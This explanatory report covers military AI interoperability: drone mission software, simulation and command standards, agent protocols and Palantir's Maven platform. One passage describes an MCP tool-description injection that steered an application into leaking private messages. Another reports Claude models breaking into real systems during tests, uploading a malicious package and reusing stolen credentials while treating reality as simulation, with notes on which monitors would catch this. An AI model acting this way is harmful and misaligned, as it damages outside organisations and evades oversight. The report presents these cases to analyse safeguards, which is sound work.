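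In later, more demanding tests, the YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A did the same in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both aircraft are due to take part in the Emerald Flag military exercise in December. An Air Force spokesperson said the service would release only limited details afterwards, so outsiders may not learn how the software performed.

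### The production and software decisions

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, after reopening the competition to all five original bidders. Their aircraft are now designated FQ-42A and FQ-44A, without the Y used for prototypes. The contracts cover the first three production lots, and the service wants at least 150 jets by the end of the decade. It has asked Congress for $996.5 million in 2027 to start buying them, plus $150 million for advance purchases.

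The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies with six-year contracts to supply mission autonomy: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. The Air Force is funding Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to prepare their software for operational use, so Anduril's Lattice is now a candidate. The first six-month phase should end around December 2026. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the three companies for another six months and choose a primary provider by summer 2027.

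The Air Force has kept the ability to switch AI software. It can order licences from any of the six companies during the contracts, and it plans a large fly-off between their products after three years. It will also pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, which gives the winner a reason to keep improving it. Modular design is valuable because modules can be replaced, but that option is useful only if another package is ready to fly.

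### How much testing does interchangeable software need?

If m types of aircraft can each carry any of k software packages, there are m × k pairings. With a common interface, engineers check each aircraft and each package against the standard once, for a total of m + k checks, instead of building a custom connection for every pairing.

These checks do not show that a particular aircraft and its software work well together. The FQ-42A prototype fired its missile from an internal bay, while the FQ-44A prototype fired from under its wing. Mission software that learned its timing on the FQ-44A might not allow enough time for the FQ-42A's bay doors to open. Differences in fuel, radar or turning ability could cause similar errors, even if every message is correct.

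The jets also have to work together. If any pairing of aircraft and software may fly next to any other, N pairings produce N(N + 1)/2 kinds of two-jet formation, including those in which both jets have the same pairing.

| Case | Aircraft types | Packages | Checks against the interface | Pairings | Two-aircraft formations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One primary provider | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The three funded packages | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
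| All six suppliers | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 78 |
| All six suppliers, with two more aircraft types | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 300 |

The number of aircraft types is likely to grow. *Up to six designs could move ahead* (Novelly, 2026) reports that several designs in the next batch may advance. Northrop's prototype, the YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by October 2026. The number of combinations also rises if the Air Force tests each pairing with each type of crewed fighter.

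Each pairing of aircraft and software needs many test runs. Suppose the Air Force wants 95 percent confidence that a pairing mishandles fewer than one in a hundred encounters of a certain kind. If the runs are independent and realistic, it needs 299 in a row without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Six pairings would need 1,794 runs. If suppliers changed the software's behaviour every month and testers started again each time, they would need more than 21,000 runs a year for one kind of encounter. Only simulation could supply that many, and its results are reliable only to the extent that it resembles real flight.

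Supporters of modular design argue that clear interfaces let testers skip whatever a change cannot affect. The Army makes this case for its weapons in *Assured Armaments Reference Architecture (AARA)* (2025), which promises less regression testing (repeating tests to check that an update has not broken anything). The argument is sound for landing, because a new patrol tactic should not alter the flight software. It is weaker within mission software that relies on trained models, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others.

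Choosing one primary provider limits the amount of testing, with just two pairings for the first batch. But the other packages will become outdated unless someone keeps testing them. Keeping one alternative ready on both jets would add 598 runs to each round in the example above, and the Air Force would be paying for software it hoped not to use. A fly-off after three years would show which alternatives were promising then, but it would not keep any of them ready in the meantime. If the service wants a replacement it can use within weeks, it needs to fund continuous testing of at least one alternative.

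### Updating the fleet and controlling the interface

The Air Force says one benefit of A-GRA is that it lets the service update its whole uncrewed fleet at once. If an enemy introduces a new way of jamming radars, a supplier could write one response and send it to every jet, regardless of manufacturer. Without a common interface, each aircraft maker would have to adapt the response separately, and some jets would fly for weeks before receiving it. A common interface would also let a faulty update reach the whole fleet.

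The benefit also depends on every jet using a compatible version of the interface. The Air Force calls UCI a "living standard" and promises backward compatibility only "where possible". If half the fleet moves to an incompatible new version, suppliers have to support both versions. With two jets and three software packages, the second version raises the number of combinations from six to twelve.

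The Air Force has the final word on changes to the interface because it owns both A-GRA and UCI and requires its CCA suppliers to comply with A-GRA continuously. No company can rewrite the interface to favour its own product, but companies help to write it because they have much of the expertise. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *OAM Brochure* gives industry consensus as the aim of Open Mission Systems. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs, which makes autonomous flight software, is helping to develop the part of A-GRA for detecting and recovering from faults. Such a company may propose the fault messages that its own software already produces, which would give it a head start even if it acted in good faith.

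The aircraft makers have more direct influence because they integrate the mission software. Shield AI and Collins need Anduril's cooperation to fly on the FQ-44A, even though they are competing with it to become the primary provider. Anduril in turn needs General Atomics to integrate Lattice on the FQ-42A, and General Atomics has its own software contract. Anduril and Shield AI cooperated before the February flight, but Lattice was not competing for the order then. The Air Force could reduce this conflict of interest by recording how long each integration takes and how many faults the aircraft maker leaves unresolved, and comparing the results across suppliers.

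New capabilities may also require messages that the interface lacks. Suppose Shield AI develops a tactic in which several jets divide a set of decoys among themselves, and no UCI message can describe the plan. The Air Force could delay the tactic until a new version of the standard includes such a message, or let the jets exchange a private message that only Hivemind can process. If it chose the private message and pilots came to rely on the tactic, another package could pass every A-GRA check and still be unable to replace Hivemind.

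## How are command, simulation and control tools joined together?

Before an uncrewed jet or a drone receives an order, a staff usually writes a plan and, if there is time, tests it against a simulated enemy. Armed forces use three kinds of software in this process. Command software holds plans, orders and maps. Simulations compute how a fight might unfold, and headquarters use them for training, wargames and testing plans. Control software steers drones and points their sensors.

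### Why the tools grew apart

Command software shows the current situation and records orders, such as for a company to seize a hill by 06:00. A simulation needs numbers that the order leaves out, such as how fast each vehicle moves and how often a missile hits. Its clock can also run faster than real time, stop, or return to the start. Control software exchanges small corrections with an aircraft over a weak radio link, and its makers avoid changing it once it has airworthiness approval. Signallers, training centres and drone units bought these tools separately and had little reason to ask for a common format.

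When command and simulation systems were not connected, people passed information between them by hand. In a typical exercise, a headquarters sent an order from its command system, and operators in another room typed it into the simulation. They then wrote up the results as reports for the headquarters. A direct connection saves much of that work and lets officers train on the equipment they would use in war. It also lets them test a plan against a simulated enemy the night before they carry it out. Connecting command software to drones removes a similar step, in which someone reads out coordinates and a pilot types them in.

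### Passing orders and reports

C2SIM is a standard for exchanging orders and reports between command systems and simulations. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, whose members come from governments, companies and universities, published it in 2020. Every system first receives the same list of units and starting positions. The command system then sends an order stating who does what, where and when, and the simulated units report their position, their condition and what they have seen. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, explains that C2SIM specifies what systems exchange and leaves open how the messages travel. UCI, the standard for the messages that direct the Air Force's uncrewed jets, also leaves this open.

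Even with a common format, a simulation may not be able to carry out every order. When a US Army team tried a draft of C2SIM at a NATO exercise in 2019, it had to write many of the simulated units' behaviours into the translation software. The officer giving orders on the command device could not change those behaviours.

Command systems from different countries also have to exchange information. Officials from six countries founded the Multilateral Interoperability Programme in 1998, and it now has 27 member nations. It maintains a data model for these exchanges, which lists what a headquarters needs to describe, such as units, equipment and tasks, and how these relate. Members derive message specifications from the model and build them into their own systems. The programme cannot make a country adopt a new version, so an army using the May 2025 specification may work beside one that still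 uses an older model, and some meaning is usually lost when they exchange information.

### Keeping several simulations in step

A multinational exercise may need several simulations at once, because one models aircraft well and another models ships. The High Level Architecture (HLA), which the engineering body IEEE publishes as standard 1516, lets them run together as a "federation". Each simulation declares which data it will supply and receive, and central software called the runtime infrastructure delivers the updates.

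The infrastructure also coordinates the simulations' clocks. If a ground simulation computes one minute of battle in 2 seconds and an air simulation takes 20, then after 20 seconds of running freely the ground battle would be nine minutes ahead. A helicopter could then destroy a tank that had already left the area. To prevent this, each simulation must give every event it sends a timestamp at least a fixed margin, called its lookahead, after its own clock time. The infrastructure lets a simulation advance only to times before the earliest timestamp that any other simulation could still send. If the air simulation has reached 09:00:00 and has a lookahead of 5 seconds, the ground simulation can go almost to 09:00:05 and must then wait. This keeps events in order, but the combined simulation can run no faster than its slowest member.

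An older standard, Distributed Interactive Simulation, has no central coordinator. Each simulator broadcasts the state of its vehicles in real time, and the others estimate the vehicles' movement between updates. This works well for pilots training in linked cockpits but poorly for running a simulated battle at 60 times normal speed to compare plans.

HLA lets each federation define its own list of objects and events. Two simulations can therefore both comply with HLA and still have no data in common until their engineers agree on one.

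### Controlling drones and sharing a map

The NATO standard STANAG 4586 divides a drone control station into a common core, which the operator uses, and a vehicle-specific module, which translates the core's standard messages into commands for one type of aircraft. A new type of drone then needs a new module instead of a new control station.

The agreement also defines five levels of control. At level 1 a unit receives a drone's data through someone else, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the camera or other payload, level 4 adds control of the flight, and level 5 adds take-off and landing. A brigade with level 3 access to an ally's drone can point its camera but cannot send the aircraft elsewhere. Buyers therefore need to ask both whether a product complies and which level it supports.

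Many soldiers see the results in the Tactical Assault Kit, the shared-map app that Krokowski helped create and that can also command connected systems. Its messages use a format called Cursor on Target, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed in the early 2000s. Each message gives an object's identifier, type and position, the likely error in that position, and when the report expires. A code records whether a person or a machine produced the report. Everything else goes into an optional section that developers can extend. The small core makes the format easy to adopt, but two apps can exchange positions correctly and still ignore each other's extra details.

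### Results from multinational trials

NATO tests connections like these at an annual exercise called CWIX. In June 2026, participants ran more than 30,000 tests on over 600 capabilities, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). A year earlier, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) reported 25,000 tests on more than 570 capabilities.

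Sommer (2026) reports in *CWIX 2026* that, at the 2026 exercise, Swiss specialists and their partners had each nation simulate its own forces in a shared environment and connected one nation's simulation to another's command system. This exposed gaps and weaknesses early enough to inform what Switzerland buys next.

NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) reports that some capabilities worked as intended, while others had problems that appeared only when systems from dozens of nations were connected. Neither NATO account gives a pass rate, so the figure of 30,000 tests shows only how much testing was done. It is also small compared with the 179,700 possible pairs among 600 systems. Most pairs never need to exchange anything, but a country that does well at CWIX has evidence only about the partners it tested with and the software versions they brought.

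### Protocols for AI agents

With the standards above, engineers usually decide in advance which program will call which. AI agents choose their tools as they work, and newer protocols support this.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to outside tools and data. A program called a server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The application hosting the model passes it this list. When the model outputs a call to a tool, the application sends a structured request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The tool could give access to a database of unit positions, a combat simulation or a drone's list of tasks.

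Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, lets AI agents work with each other. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can send it a task and receive updates on whether the work is under way, waiting for more information or finished. The sender does not need access to the other agent's tools or data, which might suit allies who are willing to share answers without revealing their sources.

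*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services and warns that its adoption has outpaced security. The protocol does not define how to tie a session to an identity, makes authorisation optional, and leaves detailed audit logs to developers. A server that a user has approved can often change what it does without the user approving it again. MCP also does not ensure that repeating a request has no further effect. That hardly matters for a weather query, but if a radio loses the confirmation of "launch one drone" and the software resends the request, two drones may take off.

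Tool descriptions create another weakness, because a model reads them as text and may follow instructions hidden there. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an application that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's descriptions steered the application into exposing private messages. To avoid notice, the server first offered a harmless description and changed it after the second use. A headquarters could face the same attack if its agent had access to both a contractor's weather tool and the brigade's plans. Connecting agents in a chain spreads the problem, since one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

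American military organisations are adopting these methods anyway. The Defense Intelligence Agency is building MCP access to its intelligence data, according to DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026). Major General Robert Kinney, the agency's AI chief, expects that within two to five years an agent managing intelligence collection will exchange information with agents for operations, logistics and planning. Kinney would always require a person in the loop for irreversible actions such as strikes, but would allow looser supervision elsewhere. Kinney named MCP but no protocol for exchanges between agents.

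In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, which it calls an "interoperable network of AI agents", built with Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The network scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders targeting options, but the department says it does not select or strike targets autonomously (Defense One, 2026). Agents in such a network can interoperate through private interfaces, so a rival supplier may not be able to add its own. The department's AI office, CDAO (2026), reported that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on its general AI service within six months.

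### One plan, from the staff to the drones

Suppose a brigade in northern Poland plans to cross a river at 06:00 local summer time tomorrow, with two drones watching a bridge upstream. There is a hospital near the bridge, and the plan forbids strikes within 500 metres of the hospital unless the brigade commander approves them. The tools might be joined as follows.

1. The command software exports the plan as a C2SIM order, along with the units' starting positions.
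2. A translator loads the order into a simulation, which adds terrain, fuel use and an enemy force.
3. An AI planner reads the order through an MCP server and proposes ten variants, such as a different crossing site or an earlier drone launch. The simulation runs each variant 50 times, because hits and breakdowns depend partly on chance.
4. Staff officers compare the results and pick variant 7, and the commander approves it.
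5. A gateway converts the drones' part of variant 7 into tasks for the control station, whose vehicle-specific module translates them into commands for the aircraft.
6. The drones report what they see. Soldiers receive the sightings in Cursor on Target, and the command software receives them as ordinary reports.

The plan changes format several times on the way, and four kinds of field have to keep their meaning throughout.

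| Field | What the staff meant | What another tool assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit identity | The drone section of 2nd Battalion | The simulation renumbered its units, so the gateway matches them by name | A different battalion's "Drone Section" gets the task |
| Coordinates | 180 metres above sea level | Heights start from the ellipsoid, the smooth surface that satellite navigation uses | The drones fly about 30 metres too low |
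| Time | 06:00 local time | 06:00 universal time | The drones arrive two hours late |
| Use of force | No strike near the hospital without the commander's approval | One field with three values: weapons free, tight or hold | The restriction disappears |

All of these messages can pass a format check. The late drones are the easiest error to notice, because the officers waiting for them will ask where they are. The missing restriction may go unnoticed until someone strikes near the hospital. Even under "tight", which allows fire only at identified enemies, a unit could strike an identified enemy vehicle parked at the hospital entrance.

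The missing restriction also makes the simulation's results unreliable. If the simulated force could strike beside the hospital, variant 7 may have won because it did so. Restoring the rule just before the drones launch would make the order legal, but the brigade would have no reason to think variant 7 was still the best. The staff would have to run the comparison again with the rule in place.

Engineers can reduce these risks by making the gateway stop when a value is missing, instead of filling in a default. They can also have it translate each task back into the staff's format and compare the result with the original. The comparison would show that the hospital rule was missing. It can miss the time error, because a gateway that ignores time zones in both directions will return the original 06:00. A countdown on the control station ("arrives in 9 hours 10 minutes") is a better check on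 the time, since an officer can compare it with a watch.

Another solution is to let the tools read and write one common store of data, so there are fewer translations to get wrong. The US Army chose this approach for its newest command system, with Anduril in the lead and Palantir as its partner, according to the Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Every tool then depends on that store and on whoever defines its categories.

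### How well do AI planners perform?

The US Air Force tested AI planning tools in its 2025 DASH experiments. In the second experiment, the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools. Fast planning shifts work from writing plans to checking them. If an officer needs three minutes to check a plan, ten plans take half an hour, longer than the staff spent writing three.

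The third experiment, with American, Canadian and British operators, produced much better results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that the best tools' plans were 97 percent viable, compared with 48 percent for plans people made without the tools. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

That is strong evidence that AI can draft usable plans, but it compares the best tool with typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error seen a few weeks earlier.

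Other projects use a simulation to catch a language model's mistakes. In Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, users discuss plans with a language model, while AFSIM, an established military simulation, calculates the results using physics. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War promised more such connections, including faster feedback between simulation and operations through a project named Ender's Foundry, according to the department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

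A plan written by a language model can read well but fail in a simulation because the models handle numerical and geometric limits poorly, according to *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The plan may send a vehicle along an impossible route or fire more ammunition than a unit has. The researchers divided planning among agents that explore routes, assess the situation and write the plan, then checked the result against hard limits. This raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with asking a language model for a plan in one step.

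They also replaced the usual scripted enemy with one that predicts where the most important units will go. The predictive enemy raised the suppression rate, a measure of how well the enemy counters a plan, by 31.8 percent. A plan that beats a scripted enemy may therefore still be fragile. All the tests used one simulator, in which the planned force follows its plan strictly, whereas real units adapt when something goes wrong.

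Choosing the highest-scoring of many simulated plans introduces a further error, because the simulation has often scored that plan too high. Suppose the true chances of success of the brigade's ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the simulation's errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The top-scoring variant can be expected to score about 22 points above average but to be only about 11 points better. With 100 variants, the true gain and the overstatement both rise to about 18 points.

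For ten variants, averaging in the scores from a second simulation with independent errors would raise the true gain to about 13 points and reduce the overstatement to about 6. A common standard such as C2SIM makes this check easier, since the brigade can send the same order to both simulations. The benefit disappears if both use the same faulty terrain data or the same wrong assumption about enemy missiles.

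The score can also be wrong. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, criticises the usual focus on tactical success and argues for testing whether models respect legal and ethical limits. By that standard, the brigade's simulation should count a strike on the hospital as a failure even if the crossing succeeds.

### When simulated and live data mix

C2SIM is useful because it lets a command system receive reports from simulated and real units in the same form, but this also means a simulated report can be mistaken for a real one. In November 1979, data from a training scenario reached the live screens of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, and looked like a mass Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the warning sensors directly and found no sign of an attack.

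Simulated reports can also displace real ones. When the brigade simulates tomorrow's crossing, the reports carry tomorrow's date. If one leaks onto the live map, software that shows the latest report for each unit will show it instead of any real report until tomorrow. Cursor on Target has a field for marking a message as part of an operation, an exercise or a simulation, but the field is optional, and a gateway that drops optional fields would make a simulated tank look real.

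Armed forces cannot keep real and simulated data entirely separate, because some training and testing mixes them on purpose, as when uncrewed jets fired missiles at digital targets.

The opposite error is for software to act on the real world while treating it as a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

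Three of the models responded differently to evidence that their environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its environment as simulated, despite clear signs that it was real. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs it continued the attack.

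Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake closer to the brigade's problem with unit identity. It identified its target as a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

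The models were not military systems. They had instructions to attack a computer and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In its recreation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. But a military planning agent shares the relevant features, because its task is to pursue an attack, its operators may tell it the attack is simulated, and its tools may be able to reach real equipment.

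Telling an agent it is in a simulation is therefore a poor safeguard. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. For the brigade, isolation would mean that the simulation and the AI planner hold no credentials that a real drone accepts. If a simulated task reached the control station by mistake, the drone would reject it, however it was labelled. Only the gateway would hold live credentials, and it would use them only after the commander's approval and only for the units named in the order.

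Isolation does not help once someone has deliberately given an agent live access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had intentional internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Monitoring can stop some of these actions, depending on what evidence the monitor uses. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A drone gateway should therefore check the destination, credentials and approval itself, and should not accept an agent's explanation as evidence that a task is only an exercise.

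## What does a military gain and give up when its commands share one company's platform?

Each tool the brigade used to plan its river crossing kept its own copy of the plan, and converting the plan from one tool to another could change it. A shared platform avoids most of those conversions because everyone works on the same records. The US military's best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies.

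The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the software from the wider project, which also includes models that recognise objects in images. Staff use the software to see those models' results alongside their other information and act on them. Most people call the system Maven.

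### From a data feed to a strike option

Each data source needs just one connector to the shared platform, though sources often use their own formats. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources through Maven, including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

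A computer-vision model labels the truck in the video, and Maven draws a yellow box around it on the screen. An analyst checks the label. If it is right, staff can propose the truck as a target, though they still have to establish that striking it would be lawful and worthwhile.

Maven then shows which aircraft and other weapons could hit the truck, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can also rank them. A drone 20 kilometres away that flies at 300 km/h would take four minutes, and a jet 150 kilometres away at 900 km/h would take ten, so a ranking by time puts the drone first. But the drone may be watching a road for a friendly convoy. If nobody entered that task, the ranking won't reflect it.

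*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how an Army version of Maven sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval. The user can then issue the order from the same screen, watch the result through the sensors, and store a damage assessment.

Large language models let users question all this data in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief said they can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help staff work out possible courses of action. Another tool uses a searchable library of disclosure policy to help officials decide which intelligence they may release to allies. Palantir gets the language models from other companies and has to replace Anthropic's after that company's dispute with the Pentagon.

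### How far Maven has spread

Maven began as a tool for a few headquarters. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, which each run US operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users. A senior official said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

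Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. The official figures fit that claim until January 2026, but suggest a doubling time of about eight months since then. They don't show how many people use Maven every day and how many have logged in only once.

In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He also moved oversight of the system to the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, which now lists a Maven program director among its leaders. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

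The Marine Corps went further in October, telling its commands to give all authorised personnel accounts on whichever networks they may use, from unclassified to top secret (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, also reported the change. The software is now used for much more than targeting, including logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

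NATO's operational headquarters, Allied Command Operations, finalised the purchase of its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting the formal requirement, and did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that the headquarters called it one of the quickest purchases in the alliance's history. The purchase was sole-source, meaning that no other supplier competed.

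NATO's standardisation agreements leave the choice of supplier to each member. With Maven, the alliance chose the supplier, and members can connect to that company's product instead of building separate links to one another. This saves a lot of work for an alliance that has struggled for decades with incompatible equipment.

NATO justified its choice of Maven by saying that nine member nations already used it in real operations. That is good evidence that the software works, but without a competition NATO could not learn whether another product would have worked better or cost less. Maven was only demonstrated at CWIX, the alliance's interoperability exercise, in 2025. An official said that technical reasons prevented official testing alongside the other systems, and looked forward to deeper involvement in 2026.

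### What the performance figures measure

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has often described the gain by pointing to the tools Maven replaced. He said in March 2026 that targeting used to involve "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. By September his count was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). These are rough recollections from the official in charge of the program, and the number probably varied between headquarters. The underlying claim is plausible, since every handover takes time and creates a chance to mistype a coordinate.

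Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, which would leave 72 minutes for analysis in a 40-hour week. The figures may be exaggerated, but even a platform that halved the time spent gathering data would give staff many times longer to analyse it.

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, told a conference covered by MeriTalk (2024) that the corps first used the exercises to practise taking in surveillance data, finding possible targets with AI, and passing them digitally to a unit that could fire. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

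Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of a famously efficient American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Probasco's team based its study on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and on watching one development exercise. The study left out details of the system because the system was still in operational use. The comparison does not include the number of targets, the time each one took, or either cell's error rate.

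The older cell also worked in a war, against people who hid and shot back, while the corps was practising. The corps's 20 people had a lot of outside help. At least 21 companies contributed to the software, some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, and a separate intelligence agency worked on the vision models. The older cell's 2,000 people probably had outside help too, so the saving in labour is unknown.

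Sharing a platform saves staff because many commands can use the same outside support. Suppose 300 engineers and analysts support Maven from outside. If only one 20-person cell uses it, the total is 320 people, about a sixth the size of the old cell. If 50 such cells share the support, each accounts for only 26 people, including its share of the support staff, or about a seventy-seventh the size of the old cell. Headquarters that each had a private tool could not divide the support staff this way.

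Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. With 20 people in the cell, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to dismiss an empty field, but it's very little for deciding whether a truck beside a house is carrying weapons.

Speed also matters less if the detections are poor. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the corps managed 84 percent. A less accurate tool can still find more vehicles if it examines more images. If analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8 of every 100 vehicles, while software that examines every image will find 60. The software will also produce false alarms, and someone has to check each one. Soldiers told Probasco's team that accuracy fell when the weather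 changed. The soldiers worked with the developers to improve the algorithm, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop. It will be harder to make sure that 100,000 users know the tool well enough to recognize when to distrust it.

CSIS reports that in the war with Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Stanley credits it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and planners usually choose an opening day's targets well in advance. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

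There is good evidence that Maven makes targeting faster with fewer people, though how much faster is uncertain. Public evidence on whether it leads to better decisions is limited.

### Easy to plug into, hard to leave

Maven users can add analytical tools from other companies while everyone still works from the same data. In March 2026 Palantir described loading detections from another company's AI into Maven, where Palantir's agents could analyse them. If one supplier's vision model is poor, a command can use a better one.

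The part of a platform that everything else plugs into is much harder to replace than the other parts. During Maven's development, a contractor called ECS Federal worked in 90-day cycles, bringing in software companies and dropping them as needs changed. At various times the program had two competing developers of the user interface, two cloud providers and several suppliers of vision models. Palantir then became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software and joined ECS as a lead contractor. After that, the program could still make the vision suppliers compete with each other, but Palantir had less reason to fear being replaced.

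Some of the difficulty of changing suppliers comes from what the government owns. The Marine Corps describes Maven as a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform", with data and interfaces that belong to the Department of Defense. This protects the department, because it can take its data elsewhere and show other companies how to connect. But Palantir's documentation describes Maven as powered by the Palantir platform, a commercial product that the company also sells to others. A new supplier would receive the data and interfaces but would have to rebuild the software that works with them.

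The way licences are paid for adds to the problem, because the people who choose the tools don't see the price. Before the March memo, CDAO paid for Maven's licences, and some Marine headquarters now receive their accounts through the combatant commands. A commander who gets Maven from someone else's budget has little reason to pay for a rival, even one that does a particular job better. Vincent asked the Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps how much the contract behind the Marine accounts was worth and got no immediate answer. The department has raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

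Users then build things inside the platform. Maven includes one tool for making AI functions without writing code and another that provides assistants that use a unit's own information. A brigade might use them to sort incoming reports or to alert an officer when a bridge closes, but what it builds may be useless on another company's platform.

The cost of leaving depends mostly on how many people need retraining, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one in 50 of Maven's 100,000 users has built a workflow, and that rebuilding each takes 40 hours, for a total of 80,000 hours. If every user also needs 16 hours of training on the new platform, that adds 1.6 million hours, or 95 percent of the total hours. At $60 an hour, the whole change would cost about $100 million before anyone paid for new software. Work would also slow during the change, which the department might refuse to accept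 in a war, whatever the price.

A supplier in this position can charge more than its rivals. If the department expected to use a new platform for four years, it would lose money by switching to an equally good product unless that product were at least $25 million a year cheaper. There is no public evidence that Palantir has used such an advantage, and officials attribute the higher contract ceiling to growing demand. But the advantage grows with every account, even if the software stays the same.

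Much of this would apply to any successful platform, including one the government wrote itself. Soldiers would still need retraining and old workflows would break. But if the government owned the platform, the department could at least hire a different company to maintain it while users carried on as before.

### Who decides what counts as a threat?

The platform's ontology, its list of categories and definitions, is the hardest part to see. In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* (2026), David Kamien argues that it matters most. Kamien is the founder and chief executive of Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security customers, and he declares an interest in the outcome of defence contracting. Rules that weakened the large platform companies could help his business.

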